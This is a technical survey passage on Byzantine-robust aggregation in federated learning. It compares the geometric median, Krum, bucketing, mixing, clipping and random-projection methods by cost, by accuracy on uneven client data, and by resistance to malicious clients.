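Weiszfeld's algorithm has no good worst-case bound on the number of passes, and Cohen and colleagues warn that it can converge very slowly or not at all. Their algorithm takes O(nd log³(n/ε)) time to find a point whose sum of distances is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. This interior-point method solves a smoothed version of the problem and then gradually removes the smoothing. Standard theory would require on the order of √n stages or more. However, they show that as the smoothing decreases, the solution can move quickly in only one direction at a time. The algorithm searches along that direction, which lets it take much longer steps and finish in O(log(n/ε)) stages.

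The theorem proves that computing the geometric median does not require n²d operations, even in the worst case, but its algorithm is less attractive in practice. For system A with ε = 0.01, log³(n/ε) is about 600 before hidden constants, while the corresponding factor for three Weiszfeld passes is 6. Pillutla and colleagues say it is unclear whether the theorem's algorithm is practical.

Cohen and colleagues also give a simpler method that samples updates at random and takes O(d/ε²) time, regardless of n. It is risky against attackers because ε measures error relative to the sum of distances to all updates, including Byzantine ones. If ten clients in A send vectors a million standard deviations long, the sum is about ten million standard deviations, and a 1% error allows an answer thousands of standard deviations from the honest mean. Preventing this requires a far smaller ε, which is practical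 when running time grows with log³(1/ε) but not when it grows with 1/ε².

### Where the n²d figure comes from

The preprint *Spectral Sentinel* (Mishra, 2025) proposes a different defence, motivated partly by the claim that the geometric median requires O(n²d) communication because of pairwise distances. This claim is wrong for two reasons. Weiszfeld's algorithm computes distances from the updates to the current estimate, not between updates. Even if it did need pairwise distances, the server could compute them from the updates it had already received, without further communication.

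Mishra's own measurements do not show quadratic traffic either. In a test with 32 clients and a model of 22 million parameters, a full exchange of gradients took 89 MB per client. One update is 88 MB, so each client sent its update about once. Sending it to all 31 others would have taken 2.7 GB. In the same test, the geometric median took 14.7 seconds per round, compared with 3.2 seconds for the baseline aggregation. Three passes over 32 updates would take around 0.1 seconds on the server assumed here, so the implementation probably accounts for most of the difference.

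The n²d figure is correct for several things that are easy to confuse with the geometric median:

- **Krum** has this cost, and Xie and colleagues contrast it with the nearly linear time of the geometric median.
- **The medoid** is the submitted update with the smallest sum of distances to the others. Computing it exactly in the obvious way takes all the pairwise distances.
- **One starting point** proposed for Weiszfeld's algorithm requires all pairwise distances, as Pillutla and colleagues note, but the passes that follow do not.
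- **A separate median for every client** takes n times the work of one. Siddika, Hossen and colleagues (2025), in *FedReFT*, compute for each client the geometric median of everyone else's updates, which comes to about 2n²d steps per pass.

The last case is practical when updates are short. Siddika and colleagues fine-tune language models by training a small set of extra parameters, as few as 1.38 million for a 3-billion-parameter model. With 50 clients, computing all 50 medians with three passes each would take about 20 billion steps, fewer than Krum takes in system A. The server could also compute one Gram matrix and then compute all 50 medians using only weights.

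Traffic does grow as n²d when there is no server and every client sends its update to every other client. In system A, 50 clients would each send 100 MB to 49 others, for a total of 245 GB per round, compared with 5 GB when they upload to a server. System B would need 5.6 TB instead of 88 GB, and C 40 TB instead of 40 GB. At 1 MB/s, a client in A would take 82 minutes to send its copies, and a client in C about 11 hours. This traffic would be the same for any aggregation rule, including a plain average.

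Changing who sends what to whom would therefore help such a system, but replacing the geometric median with a rule that needs less computation would not. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) identifies this all-to-all exchange as the bottleneck in earlier decentralised designs that keep updates private. It arranges the clients in a tree of small committees, whose size grows only with log n, and computes an approximate coordinate-wise median by secure counting. It reports tests with up to a million participants and close to a thousand times less traffic per client than the nearest competitor.

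### When the server may only see averages

Extra passes create no traffic if the server already holds all the updates, but they do if the clients use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the average of their vectors to the server. Weiszfeld's algorithm can run under this protocol because each pass is a weighted average, but Krum cannot run on averages.

Pillutla and colleagues built their method, Robust Federated Aggregation (RFA), on this fact. Each pass has three steps:

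1. The server sends the current estimate z to the clients.
2. Each client measures the distance from z to its own update and computes its weight from it.
3. The secure protocol adds up the weighted updates and the weights, and the server divides one sum by the other to get the next z.

RFA uses three passes, so it requires three times the communication of plain averaging. Each additional pass repeats the whole upload, which adds 23 minutes in system B at 1 MB/s. The clients must also download each new estimate. The total upload in system A is 15 GB per round, compared with the estimate above of about 800 GB for Krum on encrypted updates.

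Huang and colleagues shorten each pass for devices that share a wireless channel. All the devices transmit at once, and their radio signals add up on the way to the server, which receives the weighted sum. The time for a pass therefore does not grow with the number of devices. Their design sends each update within a short period when the channel stays constant, so it suits models with a few tens of thousands of parameters, hundreds of times smaller than the one in system C.

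RFA is efficient, but it assumes a weaker threat model. Each client computes its own weight, and the server cannot check it. A client that multiplies its weight by a million effectively replaces the average with its own vector. Pillutla and colleagues state that no method built only from secure averages can withstand clients that cheat during aggregation. RFA therefore protects against bad data and bad updates from clients that follow the aggregation protocol, but not against Byzantine clients in the full sense used here. Pillutla and colleagues suggest that secure hardware on the devices could provide this missing protection.

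RFA also weights clients by dataset size, so its guarantee requires the corrupted clients to hold less than half of the total weight. If clients report their own dataset sizes, the server should cap the reported values, because a few corrupted clients could otherwise gain more than half of the weight by inflating theirs.

### How RFA performed

Pillutla and colleagues compared RFA with federated averaging on two tasks, repeating each run five times. In the first, a linear model and a convolutional network recognised handwritten characters, with 1,000 writers as the clients. The second was predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with 628 roles as the clients. In some comparisons, they corrupted up to a quarter of the clients by weight, either by training them on bad data (negatives of the images or reversed text) or by having them send updates chosen to turn the average into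 its exact opposite.

RFA helped most against the reversed average, where federated averaging diverged in almost every test and RFA converged. With bad data, RFA was more accurate than federated averaging for the linear model, no better on Shakespeare, and slightly worse for the convolutional network. With little or no corruption, RFA needed about as many rounds as federated averaging, so with three passes per round it used about three times the communication. More passes helped at high corruption but wasted communication at low corruption, and three was a compromise.

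Some runs with only 10 or 50 clients per round diverged when a quarter of the clients sent adversarial updates. One likely reason is that f varies from round to round when the server picks clients at random. If a quarter of all clients are corrupted and the server draws ten, about 8% of rounds will include five or more corrupted ones, which is enough to defeat the geometric median. If the server draws 50, corrupted clients make up half the sample far less often, but it can still happen over thousands of rounds. Pillutla and colleagues calculate that, with a quarter of clients corrupted, their convergence guarantee for least-squares models on IID data needs about 700 clients per round to hold with 99% probability over 3.3 million rounds.

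## Checking whether honest clients are being rejected

The bounds for Krum and the geometric median limit the error to a multiple of the spread of the honest updates. Sampling noise largely cancels out over many rounds, but differences between groups of clients due to non-IID data persist. A rule can therefore satisfy its bound in every round while the model never learns from some honest clients.

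### Nine honest clients

Suppose nine honest clients train a two-parameter model. Six send (1, 0) and three send (0, 1) because the two groups hold different kinds of data. The honest mean is (2/3, 1/3). There are no attackers, but the server's operator cannot know this and sets f = 2.

Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its five nearest neighbours. Each (1, 0) update has five identical neighbours, so it scores 0. Each (0, 1) update has two identical neighbours and three at squared distance 2, so it scores 6. Krum returns the update with the lowest score, (1, 0), which is 0.47 away from the honest mean.

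Mishra criticises Krum and rules that filter out outliers for doing badly on non-IID data, but does not extend this criticism to the geometric median. The geometric median removes no clients, yet it also returns (1, 0) here, because the three minority clients pull away from that point with a force of 3 and the six identical updates can resist a force of up to 6. The coordinate-wise median also returns (1, 0). The trimmed mean does better, returning (0.8, 0.2) with an error of 0.19. So rules that don't filter can have the same fault. Spectral filters are at risk too, because these nine updates vary only in the direction that separates the two groups.

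Training for more rounds does not correct the error. Suppose training starts at (0, 0) and each client's update points from the current model to the model that best fits its data. Plain averaging moves the model to (2/3, 1/3), but Krum moves it to (1, 0) and keeps it there, because the distance between the minority's updates and the majority's is the same wherever the model is.

The result is less predictable when the groups are about the same size. *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns that Krum may oscillate between honest subgroups. If every client sends +1 or −1 and one side has one extra client, the mean is close to 0, but Krum and both medians return +1 or −1.

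### Accuracy without attackers

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured this effect on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They made each of the ten classes about half as large as the one before, so the largest had 500 times as many images as the smallest. Then they sorted the images by label and cut them into equal shares, one per client, so most clients held a single digit. There were 20 clients according to the text and 24 according to the list of settings, and none was Byzantine. Each accuracy below is a mean over three runs.

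| Rule | IID | Non-IID | Non-IID, updates averaged in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median (8 passes) | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The last column and last row show remedies described below. With IID data, every rule came within about a point of the plain average. With non-IID data, Krum lost 9 points and the two medians lost 16 to 18.

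These losses are worse than they look, because the test images had the same unequal class sizes as the training images. The three largest classes made up about 87% of the test images, so a model that recognised only those three digits would score about 87%. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the affected models had learned only the top two or three classes. They also note that larger batches do not help here.

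Attackers can exploit the same weakness by keeping their updates within the normal spread of honest updates, where distance does not distinguish them. Karimireddy and colleagues tested such an attack with 5 Byzantine clients out of 25, classes of equal size and non-IID data. Accuracy was 37% with Krum, 64% with the coordinate-wise median and 79% with the geometric median, compared with 93% for the plain average.

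### Averaging random groups first

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, which reduces the differences between honest updates before the robust rule runs. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s, averages each group, and passes the n/s averages to Krum or another rule. Averaging divides the variance between honest vectors by s. However, one Byzantine client contaminates its group's average, so the contaminated share of the vectors can be up to s times f/n.

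The bucket size s is therefore limited. Karimireddy and colleagues prove their guarantee for s equal to δ/(f/n), rounded down, where δ is just under 1/4 for Krum and just under 1/2 for the geometric median.

| System | f/n | Bucket size for Krum | Bucket size for the geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.25 | none | 1 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 4 |

A bucket size of 1 leaves the updates unchanged. Only C can use larger buckets with Krum, and B can't use them with either rule.

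Bucketing reduces the memory and computation needed for aggregation. The server can secretly assign clients to buckets before the round and add each update to its bucket's total as it arrives, so it stores n/s vectors instead of n. The number of pairwise distances falls by a factor of about s². With s = 2 in system C, Krum's matrix product would take 5 seconds instead of 20.

In the nine-client example, f/n is 0.22, so the formula gives a bucket size of 1 for Krum and 2 for the geometric median. Buckets of size 2 make four pairs and leave one single client. Counting the possible pairings shows that the geometric median returns (1, 0) in a third of rounds and (1/2, 1/2) in the other two-thirds. These outputs are 0.47 and 0.24 away from (2/3, 1/3), respectively, but over many rounds they average out to exactly that point.

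### Averaging nearest neighbours first

Allouah and colleagues argue that relying on random groups weakens the worst-case guarantee. They propose nearest-neighbour mixing, which uses no randomness. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including the update itself, and then runs the robust rule on these averages.

With nine clients and f = 2, each average covers seven updates. Each (1, 0) becomes the average of six copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), which is (6/7, 1/7). Each (0, 1) becomes (4/7, 3/7). Krum returns (6/7, 1/7) when run on these nine averages. Its error and the geometric median's both fall from 0.47 to 0.27. The majority still has more than its fair share of influence, because six of the nine averages are (6/7, 1/7).

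Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing turns a rule with constant κ into one with a constant of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). When f/n is small, this is of the same order as the lower limit f/(n − 2f), which Krum and the geometric median do not achieve on their own. But because of the factor of 8, mixing raises the κ guaranteed by the earlier bound for Krum from 8 to 18 in system A, from 9 to 27 in B, and from 6.75 to 6.9 in C. The guarantee improves only when f is below about a tenth of n. With f = 50 in system C, κ would fall from 6.3 to 3.1.

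The experimental results are more encouraging than the bound. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 17 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, and split the data so unevenly that most clients had images of only a few digits. They ran five attacks, and the table gives each method's lowest accuracy across them.

| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
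| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing helped a great deal, but accuracy remained about 20 points below the 98.0% that plain averaging reached without attackers. All these figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, so they somewhat overstate performance. Bucketing made the geometric median worse in this test. If the buckets were pairs, up to four of the nine could have been contaminated, which leaves the rule almost no margin.

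Finding exact nearest neighbours takes O(n²d) time, the same as computing Krum's distances. In a system like C, mixing first would therefore remove the geometric median's advantage of needing little computation. Mixing adds very little computation to Krum, because every mixed vector is a weighted sum of rows of G and the server can compute the distances between mixed vectors from the Gram matrix K. If M is the n × n matrix of mixing weights, the new Gram matrix is MKMᵀ. Computing it in system C takes about four billion operations, or 4 milliseconds on the server assumed earlier. The server then reads G once more to average the winner's n − f neighbours.

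The trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median need the full mixed vectors. Computing them takes another matrix product of the same size as the first, which adds 20 seconds in system C. Measuring the distances on shortened, randomly projected updates would reduce the computation needed for the neighbour search.

### Client momentum and clipping

Momentum reduces sampling noise by having each client send a running average of its gradients instead of its latest one, with weight β on the previous average and 1 − β on the new gradient. With β = 0.9, this averages over about ten gradients. The server does no extra work and traffic stays the same, but each client must store one more vector of d numbers between rounds. Momentum suits a few hospitals that take part in every round better than phones that the server picks at random, whose stored averages may be weeks old.

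Momentum does not help in the nine-client example, because a running average of (0, 1) is still (0, 1). Karimireddy and colleagues therefore combine momentum, which reduces the noise within each client, with bucketing, which reduces the differences between clients.

Clipping limits how far each client can move the result. In centred clipping, the server starts from a guess v, such as the previous round's output. It pulls any update further than a radius τ from v back to exactly τ away, then averages the updates. This takes one pass over G. Each client can shift the average away from v by at most τ/n.

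With v = (0, 0) and τ = 1, clipping leaves all nine updates in the example unchanged, so the server returns the exact mean. With τ = 0.5, it returns (1/3, 1/6), which points in the same direction as the mean but is half as long. A much larger τ would also return the exact mean here, but it would let attackers move the result further.

In the attack-free test above, centred clipping matched the plain average, and it reached 92% accuracy under the attack that stays within the spread of honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues strongly recommend it on this evidence. But they set the clipping radius τ to 10/(1 − β) in every test, and they acknowledge that the right radius depends on the spread of honest updates, which the server does not know. Centred clipping may also have matched the plain average because the server clipped very little. In a 2025 test with 200 clients, described below, it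 diverged under some attacks.

In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) use a truncated-quadratic loss to try to remove the bias that clipping introduces. The loss grows with the square of the distance up to a threshold and then stays constant, so an update beyond the threshold does not affect the aggregate. They estimate the spread from the updates and report that the rule still works when the server has only an estimate of f.

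The choice of threshold can determine whether an honest minority affects the result. Suppose the server applies such a loss to whole updates in the nine-client example. At the mean, the squared distances add up to 4. At (1, 0), the loss is three times the squared threshold. If the threshold is below about 1.15, (1, 0) has the lower loss and the minority has no effect on the result. Just above 1.15, the server returns the exact mean.

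### An error that no rule can avoid

The example with zeros and ones showed that no rule can distinguish a hostile minority from an unusual honest one using the updates alone. If up to two of the nine clients may be Byzantine, the honest mean could be anywhere from (6/7, 1/7), if two of the minority are hostile, to (4/7, 3/7), if two of the majority are. The midpoint, (5/7, 2/7), has the smallest worst-case error, 0.20. Krum's output of (1, 0) can be off by 0.61, and its output after mixing can be off by 0.40.

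For general n and f, κ is at least f/(n − 2f), so no rule can guarantee an error below 0.58 standard deviations of an honest update in system A, 0.71 in B and 0.35 in C. The unavoidable error grows with both f/n and the spread of honest updates.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a corresponding limit for training as a whole. Let ζ² be the average squared distance between the honest clients' exact gradients and their mean. For any algorithm, there are problems on which the final model's squared gradient norm is at least of order (f/n) · ζ², however long training lasts. With bucketing, Krum and the geometric median match this limit up to a constant factor.

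Shi and colleagues refine the limit to account for the aggregator's robustness, measured by ρ. They show that training cannot reduce the gradient below the order of √(ρ · f/n) · ζ, where f is the number of Byzantine clients the operator assumes, which may be larger than the true number. Several known methods already match this bound for general non-convex problems. The error that remains after training therefore depends on both the aggregation rule and the value of f that the operator chooses.

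These limits assume that honest clients still disagree at the best model. A very large model may violate this assumption because it can fit every client's data at once. Every honest gradient then shrinks to zero during training, and the disagreement disappears, which makes malicious gradients harder to disguise as honest ones. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach an exact solution in this case, provided that the disagreement shrinks in proportion to the gradient and is small enough relative to f/n. In their tests, wider networks had less disagreement relative to the gradient. In the nine-client example, the two groups have different best models, so the limit applies in full.

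### When plain averaging does better

Attackers who can only tamper with their data have less influence on a plain average than those who can send any vector. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies clients that have wrong labels but otherwise follow the protocol. It gives the example of an email service whose spam filter learns from users, some of whom deliberately mark spam as legitimate.

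Suppose a tenth client with wrong labels joins the nine and sends (0, −1). The plain average becomes (0.6, 0.2), which is 0.15 away from the honest mean. Krum and the geometric median still return (1, 0), with an error of 0.47. They completely remove the influence of the poisoned client, but also that of three honest clients.

Peng and colleagues turn this into a general comparison. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest mean, and ξ the largest distance for an honest client. The squared gradient that remains after training is of order (f/n)² · A² for the plain average and ρ² · ξ² for a robust rule, where ρ (defined slightly differently from Shi's) is at least f/(n − 2f) when f ≤ n/3. No practical method can reduce it below (f/n)² times the smaller of A² and ξ². The plain average is therefore optimal up to a constant whenever A is at most a fixed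 multiple of ξ.

This holds when the data are very uneven. For softmax regression, a simple linear classifier, the size of a client's input features limits its gradient, and changing the labels leaves the features unchanged. If each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has, ξ is about as large as A can be.

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten clients, one of them poisoned. When each client held one class, the plain average was the most accurate rule, though less accurate than it was without an attack. With IID data, it was clearly the worst rule for softmax regression. Peng and colleagues also varied the unevenness of the data in six steps. Only at the most uneven setting was the plain average the most accurate rule at every attack strength. At the next most uneven setting, it was the most accurate under all but the strongest attack. They tested the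 trimmed mean, centred clipping and two filters, but neither Krum nor the geometric median.

The case for plain averaging depends on the data being very uneven and on clients being unable to send whatever they like. The second condition is hard to guarantee on devices the operator does not control. Limiting the length of each update helps, because it also limits A, but a client could still send the worst vector of the permitted length in every round. An organisation that runs the training software on its own machines and worries mainly about bad labels is in a better position to use the plain average.

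### Learned weights and personal models

The remedies above still treat all clients that pass as equals. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* proposes a method called FedLAW, which learns a weight for each client during training. Each step has two exchanges:

1. The clients send their gradients, and the server uses the current weights to compute a trial model.
2. The clients send their losses and gradients at the trial model. The server raises the weights of clients with low losses and of those whose gradients agree with the weighted average.

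The server then keeps only a fixed number of non-zero weights and caps each one. If it keeps n − f weights and caps each at 1/(n − f), it excludes f clients and weights the rest equally. In the nine-client example, if each client's loss is half the squared distance to its best model, minimising the weighted loss in the first step keeps all six majority clients and one minority client. The result is (6/7, 1/7), the same as with nearest-neighbour mixing, so learning the weights does not by itself protect a minority.

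FedLAW was tested with 200 clients. On CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data and wrong labels at 40% of clients, it reached 70.5% accuracy, and the next-best method, Bulyan, reached 62.2%. With very uneven data and 40% of clients sending reversed gradients, FedLAW reached 59.4% and the next-best method 56.2%, while the geometric median and centred clipping diverged. The comparison with Bulyan is not quite fair, because 80 of the 200 clients were attackers and Bulyan is only guaranteed to withstand that many if there are at least 323 clients.

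The server's arithmetic remains O(nd), but each step needs two uploads, which at 1 MB/s take 200 seconds in system A and 46 minutes in system B. The paper argues that faster learning can make up for much of this upload time. Its main guarantee assumes that no Byzantine update is longer than the longest honest one, a condition the server can only approximate by clipping.

Another approach is to let part of the model differ between clients, since one model may not suit everyone. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), all clients share the part of the model that extracts features from the data, and each client fits its own final part, the head. The server applies a robust rule only to the shared part. Differences between clients that their heads can account for need not appear in the updates the server compares. The drawback is that the operator no longer gets a single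 model, so a new client has to fit a head before it can use the system.

### Four checks for an operator

The most direct way for an operator to check whether a rule rejects honest clients is to run the comparison described earlier, training once with the rule and once with the plain average, with no attack. The clients must be known to be honest, such as simulated clients built from the operator's own records, and the data must be split the way real clients would hold them, for example by user or by hospital. Repeating both runs with the same data shuffled among the clients shows how much of the lost accuracy comes from the split. In Karimireddy and colleagues' results, Krum lost 0.8 points with IID data and 8.9 with non-IID data, so the split accounted for about 8 points.

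During real training, the server can count how often Krum selects each client. In the nine-client example, Krum would never select the three minority clients. If every client had an equal chance, the probability of a particular client missing 40 rounds in a row would be below 1%. Reaching that threshold takes longer with more clients, about 230 rounds in system A and 4,600 in system C. Counting by group is faster. If a third of the clients share a region or a type of device, the probability of selecting none of them in 12 rounds would be below 1%.

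For the geometric median, the server can record each client's share of the final weights. With ν = 0.1, the three minority clients would together have 3.5% of the weight instead of 33%. But a skewed count does not show which clients are faulty. When Karimireddy and colleagues recorded Krum's choices among 20 clients on non-IID data, Krum almost always selected the few with wrong labels. Bucketing made the choices more even.

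The operator should measure accuracy for each class, and for each group of clients where possible, because overall accuracy can be high even when the model fails completely on rare classes. If the server has no suitable test data, clients can measure accuracy on their own data and report it. Byzantine clients can misreport it, so the operator should rely on reports from groups with many clients or from clients it trusts.

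Finally, the operator can repeat the attack-free trial with different values of f. The table shows the error in the nine-client example.

| f | Krum | Geometric median | Trimmed mean | Mixing, then Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

If the error falls as f falls, as in the last two columns, the operator can lower f to gain accuracy, with some loss of protection. If the error stays the same, as with Krum and the geometric median, the operator needs to mix the updates first or use another rule. At f = 3, the minority is no larger than the number of clients that might be Byzantine, and all four methods ignore it completely.

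## Shortening the updates before comparing them

Krum, the geometric median and the neighbour search in mixing use the updates mainly to measure distances. The server can estimate these distances from a short version of each update, made up of a few thousand random combinations of its d numbers. It returns to the full updates only to form its output.

### Random projection and Count Sketch

A random projection turns d numbers into k by computing k random combinations of them. In the simplest version, each combination gives every coordinate a random sign and adds them up. Suppose two updates differ by (3, 4), so their squared distance is 25. The signed sum is ±7 or ±1 with equal probability, so its square is 49 or 1, with an average of 25. With more coordinates, the square of a signed sum equals the squared distance plus cross terms, each as likely to be negative as positive.

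The square of a single signed sum is a poor estimate, but the mean of k such squares has a typical relative error of about √(2/k), regardless of d. That is 7% for k = 400 and 2.2% for k = 4,096. The projection is also linear, so the difference between two projected updates is the projection of their difference. The server therefore needs to project each update only once, instead of projecting the difference between every pair.

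Projecting an update this way takes kd additions. Count Sketch, which Charikar, Chen and Farach-Colton introduced in 2002 for finding frequent items in data streams, takes only d. It assigns each coordinate to one of k buckets at random, multiplies it by a random sign, and adds up the values in each bucket. The example below shortens two updates, x and y, from six numbers to three.

| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
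|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sign | + | + | + | + | − | + |
| x | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The sketch of x is (4, −2, 3) and the sketch of y is (1, 0, 3). The squared distance between the sketches is 13, while the true squared distance between x and y is 19. Depending on the signs, the same buckets give an estimate of 9, 13, 25 or 29, and these average 19. Three buckets are far too few for a good estimate, but the error shrinks as k grows, at the same rate as before.

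### Which rules can use the short versions

Krum can run on k numbers per update because its scores are sums of squared distances. If every squared distance is accurate to within a fraction ε, the true score of the update Krum selects is at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the lowest true score. The geometric median can also be computed this way, because Weiszfeld's algorithm can represent its estimate as n weights and needs only distances to recompute them. Both methods give the server one weight per client, which it can apply to the full updates.

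The server cannot compute the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean from shortened updates. In the earlier example, five clients sent (1, 2), (2, 2), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (−56, −6), and the coordinate-wise median was (1, 1). Suppose the server shortens each update to the sum of its two coordinates, which gives 3, 4, 2, 3 and −62. The median of these sums is 3, but the coordinates of (1, 1) add up to 2. The server also cannot recover the two coordinate medians from the sums. Giving each client a single weight would not produce them either, because the median can come from a different client in each coordinate.

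### Projected Dimensionality Reduction

Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, turn this idea into a general method, Projected Dimensionality Reduction (PDR). In each round:

1. The server generates a random k × d matrix. Each entry is zero with probability 1 − 1/s, and otherwise √(s/k) or −√(s/k) with equal probability.
2. It multiplies every update by the matrix, which gives n vectors of k numbers.
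3. It runs Krum, the geometric median or a similar rule on the short vectors to get a weight for each client. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1.
4. It outputs the weighted sum of the original updates.

Zuo and colleagues give Krum's running time as O(nd + n²k) with projection, compared with O(n²d) without it. For the geometric median, only the projection and the final sum involve d, and each pass in between takes O(nk) time.

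The tests of PDR used 50 clients, k = 4,096, s = 8 and three sets of labelled images: TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. The table shows results on TinyImageNet with moderately uneven data. The attackers sent the honest mean, shifted by 0.7 standard deviations in every coordinate. Times are for aggregation on the server.

| Rule | Byzantine clients | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, with PDR | Time, original | Time, with PDR |
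|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 32.3% | 32.9% | 8.7 s | 0.17 s |
| Krum | 30% | 31.6% | 29.6% | 8.7 s | 0.17 s |
| Geometric median | 10% | 54.8% | 54.5% | 2.9 s | 0.24 s |
| Geometric median | 30% | 54.2% | 54.1% | 2.9 s | 0.24 s |
| Bulyan | 10% | 54.6% | 53.7% | 9.4 s | 0.23 s |
| Bulyan | 30% | 49.7% | 42.7% | 9.1 s | 0.22 s |

PDR lowered the geometric median's accuracy by less than one point in every comparison on TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 where it converged. With 30% Byzantine clients, PDR lowered Bulyan's accuracy by 2 to 8 points under three of the four attacks, on both datasets and at both levels of unevenness. The fourth attack, a small reversed copy of the honest mean, sharply cut Bulyan's accuracy or stopped it from converging even without PDR.

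Bulyan does not fit PDR well, because its second stage averages a different set of clients' values in each coordinate, which one weight per client cannot reproduce. With 15 attackers among 50 clients, standard Bulyan would also have no values left to average, because θ − 2f is negative. The tested version must therefore have assumed a smaller f or changed the second stage.

The CIFAR-10 results are too noisy to support firm conclusions. With 30% of clients sending the small reversed copy of the honest mean, PDR raised Krum's accuracy from 64% to 75% when the data were moderately uneven, but lowered Bulyan's from 35% to 25% when they were more uneven. The gains may come from projection acting as regularisation, as Zuo and colleagues suggest, but variation between runs seems at least as likely. Across the settings they tested, the projected geometric median's accuracy ranged from 67% to 74%,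 with no clear pattern in k or s. The reported accuracies are also the highest reached during training.

### What k = 4,096 guarantees

PDR's proof requires the projection to keep the length of every possible combination of the n updates, because the error in the output is such a combination. With probability at least 1 − p, all squared lengths are accurate to within a fraction ε if

k ≥ (18/ε²) · (n + 2 ln(2/p))

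With n = 50, k = 4,096 and p = 1%, this gives ε ≈ 0.52. The part of the guaranteed error floor that comes from Byzantine clients grows by a factor of (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), or about 3.1. For the guarantee to cover all 100 rounds of the experiments with the same probability, ε rises to 0.55 and the factor to 3.5. Zuo and colleagues' theorem therefore allows a threefold increase at the setting they tested, although they describe the acceleration as almost free. The required k also grows with n, so System C would need about 70,000 numbers per client for the same ε.

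For Krum, the bound is much too pessimistic, because Krum needs only the pairwise distances to be accurate. At k = 4,096, the typical error in a squared distance is 2.2%. If the errors are roughly normal, all 1,225 distances among 50 clients are accurate to within 10% with about 99% probability. The update Krum selects then has a true score at most 1.22 times the lowest true score, which raises the earlier bound on κ in system A from 8 to only 9.2.

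### Where the time goes

The projection's O(nd) running time has a large constant factor. With k = 4,096 and s = 8, each coordinate of an update contributes to about 512 of the k outputs, so the projection takes about 512nd steps. Krum's exact distances among 50 clients take only about 25nd. For system A, the projection matrix would also have about 13 billion non-zero entries, ten times the number of entries in G, so the server would need to generate it in pieces from a random seed. Count Sketch avoids both problems because each coordinate contributes to only one output.

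The times below are for the server assumed earlier, with k = 4,096 and three passes for the geometric median.

| System | Krum, exact | Krum, PDR's matrix | Krum, Count Sketch | Geometric median, exact | Geometric median, Count Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.13 s | 1.3 s | 0.05 s | 0.2 s | 0.1 s |
| B | 2.8 s | 23 s | 0.9 s | 3.5 s | 1.8 s |
| C | 20 s | 10 s | 0.4 s | 1.6 s | 0.8 s |

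Sketching speeds up Krum in system C the most, because it has the most pairs of updates to compare. The geometric median becomes only about twice as fast, because the server still has to read G twice, once to sketch the updates and once to form the weighted sum.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with the 50-fold speedup that Zuo and colleagues measured for Krum. System A has as many clients as their tests, and exact Krum takes 2.5 seconds there even with a loop over pairs. Their unprojected Krum took 8 to 9 seconds, so a slow implementation probably accounts for much of the gap. Their projected times are also surprising, because Krum took about 0.07 seconds in nearly every setting although the projection's arithmetic should have varied 16-fold. An operator should compare any projected rule with exact distances from a Gram matrix before adopting it.

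### Why clients must not know the projection in advance

In the six-coordinate example, coordinates 3 and 6 share a bucket and a sign. A client that knows this can add 1,000 to coordinate 3 and subtract 1,000 from coordinate 6. The update x becomes (4, 1, 1002, 0, 3, −999), but its sketch is still (4, −2, 3). For any linear map from d numbers to k, there are at least d − k independent directions in which an update can change without changing the map's output. In system A, d − k is nearly 25 million. Krum could select the altered update as if it were x, and the server would then apply all of its coordinates, including the two large ones.

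The error estimates above therefore hold only if clients choose their updates without knowing the projection matrix. A central server can ensure this by drawing a new random seed after the last update arrives. Zuo and colleagues mention that the server can regenerate the matrix each round to resist attackers who adapt. Reusing a secret matrix is riskier, because attackers see each new model and can work out which of their updates the server accepted.

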